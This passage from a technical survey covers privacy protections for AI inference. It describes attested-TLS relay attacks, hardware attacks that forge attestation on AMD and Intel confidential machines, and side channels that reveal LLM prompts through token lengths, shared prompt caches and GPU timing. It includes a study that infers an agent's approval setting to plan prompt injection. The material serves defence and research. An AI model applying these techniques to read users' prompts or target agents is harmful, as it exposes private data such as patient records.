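The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for several attacks on processors and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence because it includes physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which received no score, and chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. The draft also counts the original Cocos AI flaw three times in its total of 14 published advisories, because three bodies recorded it.

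Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called the core of confidential computing broken. Anjuna says the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, but not the hardware or remote attestation. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so it has an interest in this reading, but the distinction is correct because a better protocol could prevent the relay attack without changing the chips.

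### Affected systems and proposed repairs

The researchers told a vendor about the relay attack in October 2025, and the vulnerability became public in early 2026. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers Cocos AI on both AMD and Intel hardware. *TLS and TEEs*, written for the vendor by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the design and its limitations. The table shows the situation in September 2026, mainly as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues describe it.

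| System or protocol | Reported attack | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's RA-TLS | Diversion | Named in the diversion research |
| IETF draft on TLS attestation | Diversion and relay | Its authors withdrew it in July |
| Cocos AI | Relay | Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 affected; vendor published advisories |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation | Relay | Archived in July |
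| Privasys | Diversion and relay | Two components moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Relay | Vendor published an advisory; researchers still considered it vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing | Relay | Researchers still considered it vulnerable |

Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attack. In an April 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that the vendors had acknowledged the attacks. The September draft lists the dates when Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys did so, but gives no date for Meta.

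Relay and diversion need different fixes. To prevent relays, Sardar proposes asking for the evidence after the handshake, when both sides already share secret session keys. The server includes a value derived from those keys in its report. An attacker who has one session with the hospital and another with the genuine machine has two sets of keys, so a report from the second session doesn't match the first. In April, researchers were still formally checking this proposal.

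To prevent diversion, the client must also know whose machine it has reached. The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS, and a draft of its requirements calls for attestation to complement ordinary server authentication, not replace it. Under the draft, the evidence should also contain an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine. *TEE Anchor* takes a similar approach, with a second source of evidence that the machine belongs to a particular organisation.

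The working group had not settled on a design by September. A competing draft keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds another round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that the later round may be enough to prevent relays, in which case the earlier one only adds complexity. Their argument is reasonable, though Sardar is also an author of the rival proposal. The group is making formal verification part of its work, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

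Companies may not want to rewrite software that already uses TLS. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which runs alongside an existing service and attests that the server's current key material came from inside the protected machine. It holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, then lets the connection continue normally. Its developers tested it on confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon.

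All these identity checks rely on the named organisation being trustworthy. If the AI company had tampered with one of its own processors, the hospital's check would still pass, because the machine does belong to the company.

### Hiding which user sent a request

An operator that controls one compromised machine may want to send a particular user's requests there. An anonymous relay makes this harder by hiding which user sent each request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a standard called Oblivious HTTP for this. The client encrypts its request for the service and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the user's network address but cannot read the request, while the service receives the request without the address. The operator can then read only the requests that happen to reach the compromised machine.

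This protection fails if the relay and the service share their records. Apple uses two outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, as relays, so users have to trust that neither cooperates with Apple to identify them.

Each user also needs to receive the same encryption key as everyone else. Trail of Bits found that a malicious server in Meta's system could give each user a different key and later recognise them by it. Apple counters this by publishing its keys in the transparency log.

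The hospital would benefit less from a relay than a private person would. If the hospital signs in with its own account, the account identifies it even when the relay hides its network address. The documents may also name the patient, and they are readable on the inference node.

### What outsiders can verify in each service

*OpenPcc* compares services on seven properties:

- encryption all the way to the inference node
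- deletion of user data after each request
- reproducible builds
- user anonymity
- remote attestation
- separation between the company that runs the service and the one that vouches for its hardware
- use of hardware that anyone can buy

Encryption to the node and deletion are claims about how the software behaves. A service can document both carefully, but outsiders can confirm them only if they can inspect the software and check that the service is running it.

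Some of the grades in *OpenPcc* contradict its text. Its table gives Google full marks for separation of trust, but the text criticises Google for running both the service and the hardware root of trust. The table gives Anthropic no credit for attestation, but the text lists Anthropic's design among those that include it. The text is right, because Anthropic's 2025 white paper with Pattern Labs makes attestation part of the design, though users have no public service to test. The table also gives the paper's own system full marks in every column, but the prototype still reveals the user's network address to the gateway and starts from a Debian system image that does not meet the paper's requirement for reproducible builds.

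The next table compares six systems on the properties that matter most to an outside checker. The survey in *OpenPcc* does not cover Meta, Cohere or OpenAI.

| System | Evidence about the running software | Source code and builds | Anonymous relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Devices check measurements against a public log | System images public, source partly public; outsiders cannot rebuild the whole | Yes |
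| Google Private AI Compute | Attestation, but no public program to compare it with | Neither source nor programs public | Yes |
| Meta Private Processing | Attestation, with the relay weakness described above | Not fully reproducible in late 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere Model Vault | Attestation report with each inference, according to Cohere | Cohere plans to publish the serving software | None described |
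| OpenAI Private Inference | No technical details published at announcement | None published at announcement | None described |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | Attestation planned; no public service | Nothing published | Not included |

Apple offers outsiders the most to examine. Researchers can download the system images, study them in a virtual environment that Apple provides, and read the source of some security-critical components. They can identify what is running, but they cannot rebuild all of it. Google's users can get evidence that a measurement matches, but without the program or its source they cannot tell what the measurement represents.

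Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer a separate deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Cohere added a version that runs on Intel or AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once at startup or for each request. If it happens only at startup, the customer has no fresh evidence about the machine's later state.

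Cohere registers its approved measurements with Intel Trust Authority, and Intel can confirm that a machine matches them. But Cohere chooses which software to approve, so software that logs prompts could still pass Intel's check. Auditors could look for logging once Cohere publishes the serving software.

OpenAI's Private Inference was at a much earlier stage when OpenAI announced a limited test in late November 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost. A project leader said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity. Until OpenAI explains which measurements customers can check and what to compare them with, customers cannot verify its claim that it cannot read their prompts.

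### When the operator also makes the chip

Apple operates Private Cloud Compute, designs its processors, and runs the authority that certifies them. An insider at Apple or a flaw in its hardware could therefore undermine the whole chain, with no independent party in a position to notice. For example, Apple could certify a modified processor that reported a measurement from the public log while running different software. The user's device would receive a valid signature and a measurement that matched the log.

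Attestation still restricts what most people inside such a company can do. An administrator who installs altered software on a server, or an intruder who takes over the server through the network, cannot make the hardware report the approved measurement without defeating the chip or obtaining its signing keys. The public log also gives researchers a fixed record to examine, so a harmful change in an official release would leave evidence.

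Apple's control over manufacturing also lets it check the hardware for Private Cloud Compute. It takes X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards, compares them with reference images and later inspects a sample of the machines in use. When a service runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips, Intel's signature doesn't show whether somebody in the data centre has attached a probe to the memory.

The better arrangement depends on whom the user distrusts. If the hospital fears a dishonest employee or an outside intruder, Apple's combination of controlled hardware and public releases may protect it as well as a service on commercial chips would. If the hospital fears that the company itself will choose to read the records, it needs hardware whose signing keys the company does not control, and it must still consider who has access to the machine.

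Google's service falls between the two. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP to protect the CPU, so AMD vouches for the CPU. The model runs on TPUs, processors that Google designs, and Google provides their attestation. Even if AMD's protection works perfectly, the user depends on Google's evidence for the chip that does most of the computation on the prompt.

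## Attacks that break the hardware protection

When the hospital sends a discharge letter to a protected machine, its belief that the operator cannot read the letter rests on four premises:

1. The chip stops the operator's software from reading or changing the confidential virtual machine's memory.
2. The firmware sets up this isolation correctly when the machine starts.
3. Only genuine hardware holds the key that signs attestation reports.
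4. Nobody has physically tampered with the machine.

The hospital also has to assume that the approved software doesn't pass prompts on, because attestation cannot establish this. Even with harmless software, the operator may be able to read the letter if any of the four premises is false. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published laboratory attacks on all four.

### Flaws in the chip

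In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A running program keeps temporary data on a stack, and the processor uses a stack pointer to track the top of the stack. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that an operator who controls the host can move this pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. The program then uses the wrong data or continues at the wrong instruction, without the operator having to decrypt the memory.

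The researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel, the central part of its operating system. An attacker with this control could read any prompt the virtual machine was processing. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates in July and October 2025 to its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Because the attacker's code must share a processor core with the victim, the researchers also advise operators to consider turning off core sharing for sensitive virtual machines.

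A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack that exposes data AMD processors leave behind in a cache, in November 2026. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, although it had modified the machine to pause while the processor held the key. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

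Because AMD can fix such flaws, the strength of a machine's isolation depends on which updates it has. A dishonest operator has a reason not to install them, so the hospital's software needs to check the versions in the attestation report and refuse old ones.

### Fabricked and the firmware

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A small security processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts. In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), the attacker changes how the chip routes memory traffic so that the security processor's writes never reach the table. The server then reports a successful start, but the hypervisor can still access memory that the table should have blocked it from reaching.

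An attacker using Fabricked needs control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard's startup firmware, but not physical access. AMD's published threat model treats both pieces of software as untrusted, so the attack breaks a guarantee that AMD offers.

Schlüter and colleagues used the attack to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory, and to forge attestation reports. The operator could use debug mode to read the hospital's prompts after an honest attestation, or use a forged report to pass off software that logs prompts as the approved release. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors and required no code inside the victim's virtual machine.

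AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), in April 2026. The advisory covers Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and lists the minimum firmware version that a patched machine should show in its attestation report.

AMD gave Fabricked a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, rating its impact as high on integrity but none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems inconsistent with an attack that lets the hypervisor read protected memory. A hospital that relied on the score to decide which updates were urgent could leave patient records exposed for longer than it realised.

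The fix also failed to prevent a related attack, *Mior*, which an ETH Zurich team presented in November 2026. *Mior* again interferes with the table during startup, but this time the attacker redirects the security processor's traffic to a device under their control, such as a graphics card. The device returns the values needed to pass the startup checks. The team read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts and also forged attestation reports.

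Mior requires the same control of the hypervisor and startup firmware as Fabricked. It also requires a suitable device, which a GPU server may already contain. The team tested only one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. The Hacker News reports that AMD's list includes security firmware dated 12 August, but AMD did not plan to give server makers the full platform firmware until December, so in late November a customer could not assume that a server with the Fabricked fix was also safe from Mior.

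Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's startup process, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, so these results don't show that Intel's process is safer. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among the more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that November.

### TEE.fail and the attestation key

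An attacker with physical access can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to observe the traffic between them. Intel and AMD encrypt this traffic, but it might still be useful to an eavesdropper.

The encryption is vulnerable because it is deterministic. If the processor writes the same value to the same place in memory twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. If that place can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer who works out which ciphertext means "yes" can recognise it from then on without learning the encryption key. The attack works well on data with few possible values, but much less well on the varied text of a discharge letter.

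Some cryptographic software repeatedly looks up values from a small table while it uses a secret key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recognised those values in encrypted memory traffic and reconstructed the key. They built the equipment to monitor the traffic for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system to steer the right data through the one memory channel they could watch.

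The researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports. Intel listed the server as "UpToDate", so no client could have rejected it for missing a patch. Anyone with this key can sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no hardware protection. The operator could open up one server, take its key and run the hospital's model on ordinary machines, all of which would pass the hospital's check. An outsider with the same key would still have to divert the hospital's connection.

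The attack also undermines NVIDIA's attestation, although it doesn't breach the GPU's own memory firewall. The hospital relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that a GPU report describes the GPU doing its work, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

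The published demonstration on AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature was meant to prevent such attacks by stopping the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a board from reading the memory connection directly.

Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

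### DDRop and missing freshness

Memory is fresh if every read returns the latest value written to that address. Encryption doesn't guarantee this, because an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. The processor's access controls stop a hypervisor from restoring old data, but they don't stop an interposer, which sits on the memory bus outside the processor.

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026. The attack uses an interposer board to discard selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old value as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that the parts cost $159 per device when building ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker must control the server's software and visit the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the board, after which the attack is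 carried out entirely through software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can reach. A virtual machine under their control could then read and write any address in the server. What they could do with this access depended on how the operator had configured TDX:

- In the default mode, they could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original settings. Each attempt to switch on debugging had a 50% chance of success. The victim's attestation status stayed the same throughout.
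- An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents an attacker from altering data encrypted under another virtual machine's key. But the attacker could still replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of an approved one, and so obtain a valid report for software with a back door.

Insisting on the optional mode would therefore give the hospital some protection, because that mode protects a virtual machine already running its approved software. But the hospital still could not recognise a malicious virtual machine with a forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited and adds that a simple software patch is not feasible because the weakness is in the hardware.

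Two older attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, traces both to memory encryption that lacks integrity and freshness protection. The table compares them with the attacks on DDR5, the type in current servers.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost | Main results |
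|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Observes traffic | About $1,000 | Forged attestation on Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under $50 | Access to Intel SGX memory; false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Observes traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Access to Intel TDX memory and forged attestation; less on AMD |

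The DDR5 attacks also became harder to notice. TEE.fail required slowing the memory down so that the attack equipment could keep up, and an attentive administrator might have noticed the reduced speed. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed.

### Why large memories lack freshness

The processor can detect an old value only if it stores something about the latest version of every block of memory. If it keeps an eight-byte counter for each 64-byte block and increases the counter at every write, the counters take up an eighth as much space as the data. That is 64 megabytes for 512 megabytes of protected memory and 125 gigabytes for a terabyte.

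The processor chip can't hold 125 gigabytes of counters, so they have to go in ordinary memory, where an attacker with an interposer could restore old counters along with old data. The processor therefore needs counters for the blocks of counters, then counters for those, until the last block fits on the chip. If each block holds eight counters, 512 megabytes of memory requires about eight levels and a terabyte about twelve. Some levels will be in the processor's cache, but a read may still have to wait for several others to arrive from memory.

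Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory against the replay of old data. The server version dropped that protection and adopted deterministic encryption to support a terabyte. The weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop both come from that decision. A counter that changed at every write could have prevented both, because the processor could also have mixed the counter into the encryption so that the same value no longer produced the same ciphertext.

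An attacker can sometimes make a processor use old data without physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw that lets a malicious hypervisor make the security processor copy outdated memory and lose a virtual machine's recent changes. The attack requires precise timing, and AMD lists the flaw as a risk to integrity only. AMD still treats it as a product vulnerability because the attack is done in software.

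### Who can accept the chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise leaves the company's earlier position on such attacks unchanged. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

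The reply is consistent with the companies' documentation, but it fits poorly with the usual argument for TEEs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. If the protection doesn't cover physical attacks, the company that runs the chip must also secure it against anyone who can open the server. Whether this is acceptable to a customer depends on whom the customer is worried about.

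If the hospital uses a guarded data centre and trusts the cloud company, but fears remote intruders or other customers, the reply is mostly adequate. An intruder on the network cannot install an interposer, and an operator that inspects its hardware, as Apple does, might find one. Fabricked and Mior are the greater danger, because an intruder who took over the host's software and firmware could use them remotely. The hospital also has to confirm that its connection ends in the guarded data centre, because of diversion attacks.

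A guarded building doesn't remove all physical risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who tamper with memory modules during delivery, and authorities who compel a company to grant access. Building security does little to stop the last two.

The reply fails if the hospital wants protection from the cloud company itself, which owns the servers and can open them at any time. The hardware then makes spying harder and more likely to leave traces, but the hospital still relies on the company's honesty.

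TEE.fail and DDRop are less of a threat if the hospital distrusts only the AI company and that company rents its machines. The AI company would then have no physical access to the machines and would need the cloud company's help to use either attack. An AI company that runs its own data centre would not need help.

Some blockchain networks let anyone anonymously contribute a computer if it can produce a valid attestation report. These hosts have unlimited physical access to their machines and often a financial reason to cheat, so the networks need protection against physical attacks, which the chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for Ethereum users. They found that a dishonest host could read BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected.

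One compromised host can expose every user's data. In the Secret network, every node that validates transactions holds the same master key. Researchers extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed all of the network's confidential data.

After TEE.fail, several of these networks began to check whether a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors in places they consider secure. This restores some protection by excluding anonymous hosts, although the networks set out to let such hosts take part.

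## What timing, packet sizes and shared caches reveal

Even if all four premises hold and the hospital's confidential virtual machine works as intended, an outsider may still learn something about the doctor's question through a side channel. A side channel leaks information through timing, sizes or physical effects instead of through the data itself. Encryption hides the words of a message but not its length or when it was sent, and requests inside a TEE still take different amounts of time. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists leakage during token-by-token generation among six open problems for confidential computing.

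### Topics from encrypted traffic

Many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. With the ciphers that TLS commonly uses, each encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed number of bytes. If every message holds one token, anyone recording the traffic can work out each token's length. An answer that begins "The patient should" would show up as tokens of 3, 8 and 7 characters, counting the spaces. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess whole sentences from such sequences of lengths.

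In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify the topic of the question instead. Their attack only requires recording traffic between the user and the service, which an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network could do. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them, and tested the classifiers on 20 phrasings not used in training.

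The table gives the best result for one model from each of nine providers. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% means perfect separation and guessing would score roughly 50%. All the measurements predate the fixes.

| Provider and model | Score | Tokens per message | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1 | September 2025 |
| xAI Grok 3 mini | 99.9% | 1 | August 2025 |
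| DeepSeek R1 | 99.4% | 1 | None reported |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Plus | 99.1% | 4.4 | None reported |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 1 | August 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 | None reported |
| Microsoft GPT-4o | 90.1% | 1 | October 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 | None reported |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.5% | 1 | None reported |

Real surveillance is harder because few conversations are about the topic the observer is looking for. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with one such conversation in 10,000. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

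This projection is weaker than it sounds. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of all conversations on the topic instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would account for the entire drop, and a test of that size can't establish whether false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. Microsoft's own account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the volume and diversity of the data limit the estimates.

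The risk can be greater with speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The main model accepts more tokens at once when the text is predictable, so the traffic pattern depends on the text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study of an attack that identifies which of 50 known prompts a user sent. Across four decoding methods, the attack was right 77.6% to 100% of the time when the model's output had little randomness. With more randomness, accuracy for one of the methods fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

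### Hiding the lengths

OpenAI now adds a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text of varying length, to each streamed message. Microsoft copied this for its Azure service, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". McDonald and Bar Or tested padding and two other defences on GPT-4o mini:

- **Random padding** reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. It adds some traffic to every message.
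- **Grouping five tokens** in each message reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. At 50 tokens per second, the first word would appear about 0.08 seconds later.
- **Injecting fake messages** reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3%. It typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably to send fewer messages rather than for security. But Alibaba's groups, which averaged 4.4 tokens, did little to protect its users, so each provider has to test its own service.

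Microsoft considers that padding has reduced the risk on Azure to the point where the attack is no longer practical. The published evidence for this is thin. McDonald and Bar Or don't estimate how many rare conversations an observer could still find after padding. In their main survey, the same classifier had scored 91.3% on the unpadded model, lower than the 92.9% it scored on the padded model in the later test. Scores evidently vary between rounds of data collection by as much as the padding changed them.

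The hospital could turn streaming off and wait for the complete answer. An observer would then see only the answer's total length and how long it took. If the support check returns either "supported" or "unsupported", length still reveals the verdict to anyone watching the encrypted connection, because the second reply is two characters longer. Padding both verdicts to the same length would prevent this and add only a few bytes.

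### Prompt caches shared between customers

When a server reuses the KV cache of an earlier request, the first token of the new answer arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker with an ordinary account can test a guess at another customer's prompt by sending it and timing the reply. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone's traffic or have access to the machine.

Suppose the hospital's software begins every prompt with the patient's name, followed by 2,000 tokens of standard instructions that the attacker knows. The attacker sends the same text with three different names. The response times here are invented:

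| Name in the attacker's prompt | Time to first token (invented) |
|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 410 ms |
| Maria Lund | 130 ms |
| Jonas Holm | 395 ms |

The fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the form with Maria Lund's name. A wrong name gets a slower reply because the server can reuse a cached passage only up to the first difference, so it has to reprocess all 2,000 tokens after the name. If the hospital put the standard text first and the name last, a wrong guess would make the server process only a few extra tokens, and the attacker would probably not notice the delay.

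The attacker gets only one clean measurement per name. Sending a prompt with Anna Berg's name caches it, so a second attempt would be fast whether or not the hospital had asked about her. Waiting for the server to discard the attacker's copy doesn't help much, because the server may discard the hospital's copy as well.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such caches at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared the second prompt's response time with that of an entirely new prompt. They repeated this 250 times and accepted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

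The researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI and Azure did so only for a model that turns text into numbers for search. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI closed its shared cache. The audit is two years old, so the providers' settings may have changed since.

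Gu, Li and colleagues could tell a cached prompt from a new one fairly reliably when prompts were long, with scores mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy held up for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as prompts became shorter. They also tried to reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, but failed because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token.

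Researchers have done better in the laboratory. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites earlier attacks that recovered prompts or recognised known ones with success rates of 99–100%. Gu, Li and colleagues examined one laboratory attack of this kind and doubted it would work on a real service. The attackers ran it without network delays, cleared the cache whenever they needed a fresh measurement, and used over 200 measurements per token. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) also reports that the timing signal becomes unreliable when requests compete for the server.

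The realistic danger is therefore an attacker who already knows most of the prompt and wants to confirm one detail, as in the example. *Governing the KV Cache* measured a large timing difference on an NVIDIA A100, where the wait for a cached prompt was about 22% of the wait for a new one. It also reports that three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and LMCache, look up cached text by its tokens alone, regardless of which customer sent it.

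### Separate caches, delayed replies and wiping

Giving each user a separate cache stops this leak between users. An operator can do this by including a secret value for each user, called a salt, in the lookup. DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user at the time of the audit. Separating caches only by organisation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, would still let one hospital employee test whether a colleague had asked about a particular patient.

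Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that separate caches made the median wait for the first token about 45% longer with a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load. With smaller models, separation multiplied the wait several times as load rose. Gu, Li and colleagues had expected little slowdown, since different users rarely send long prompts with the same opening. The slowdown depends on how much text customers' prompts have in common. If thousands of customers use an app that starts every request with the same long instructions, the server must process and store those instructions separately for each customer. A hospital whose prompts begin with its own documents would see little slowdown.

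Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and delaying suspicious replies. Their system, Mirage, counts how many different continuations each account tries after the same sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a normal reply. If the account quickly tries a second, Mirage holds the reply for nearly the longest wait that is normal for an uncached prompt. It delays every later token by the same amount so that the tokens don't arrive in a burst. The GPU works on other requests in the meantime. In tests on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, this reduced three published attacks to little better than guessing.

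The argument for Mirage is that an attacker needs many guesses. If a secret contains *H* bits of uncertainty and each timed reply reveals at most *C* bits, the attacker needs at least about *H/C* replies. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely names takes about 10 bits, so the attacker needs at least ten yes-or-no replies, and far more if they test one name at a time. The protection is weak when there are few possibilities. If the attacker knows that the hospital asked about one of two patients, a single undelayed guess is enough, because a slow reply points to the other patient. An operator can delay that guess too, but then the first honest user of a sensitive passage also has to wait.

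Wiping the KV cache after each request is stricter than separating it. *OpenPcc* requires the server to erase the cache and the decrypted prompt before the response leaves the machine. Taken literally, this rules out streaming, because the server needs the cache until it has computed the last token. The paper's survey of public documents gives Apple's and Google's services full marks for deleting user data and Anthropic's design partial marks.

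Wiping the cache also stops customers from reusing their own text. For the support check, the server would have to process the hospital's three documents again from the beginning. Yan and Zhang say caching can cut waiting time by up to 73%, which gives an idea of the saving the hospital would lose on long documents.

### Neighbours on the same GPU or server

Cloud companies may also let different customers run programs on one GPU, or on separate GPUs in one server. An attacker can then run a program there and measure how the victim's work slows it down, without sending the model anything.

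In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a shared GPU to infer whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, had been instructed to act immediately or to ask for approval first. Someone planning a prompt injection would want to know which agents act without asking.

The agent's model was a mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The instruction influenced which experts ran, and the serving software ran each one as a separate job. The attacker repeatedly timed a small program of their own, and the pattern of delays differed between the two settings. On one A100 GPU, Fu and colleagues identified the setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

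The attacker needed a lot of help. They knew the model, both possible instructions, the exact task and the order of the requests, and they could rehearse both settings on the same GPU, which no other customer was using. The measurements also raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. On a GPU in confidential mode, which serves only one virtual machine, the attacker's program would have to run inside the hospital's own protected virtual machine.

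Fu and colleagues also tested a defence in which a separate program applies the approval rule after the model proposes an action. With this defence, the model's computation no longer depends on the rule, and their timing classifier stopped working. The separate program needs trustworthy information about each action and who authorised it, which is hard to supply for open-ended tasks.

Renting a separate GPU doesn't always prevent such leaks. GPUs in one server may share a memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker on one GPU timed reads of their own memory while a language model ran on another. The reads slowed down while the model was generating, so the length of the slowdown indicated the length of the answer.

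An attacker who could tell where each request began and ended produced estimates of answer length that had a rank correlation of 0.95 or higher with the real lengths, for five models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. Those lengths were fixed in advance, and the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop. The attack failed on about a third of new runs, usually because the attacker's baseline drifted or the requests came too close together.

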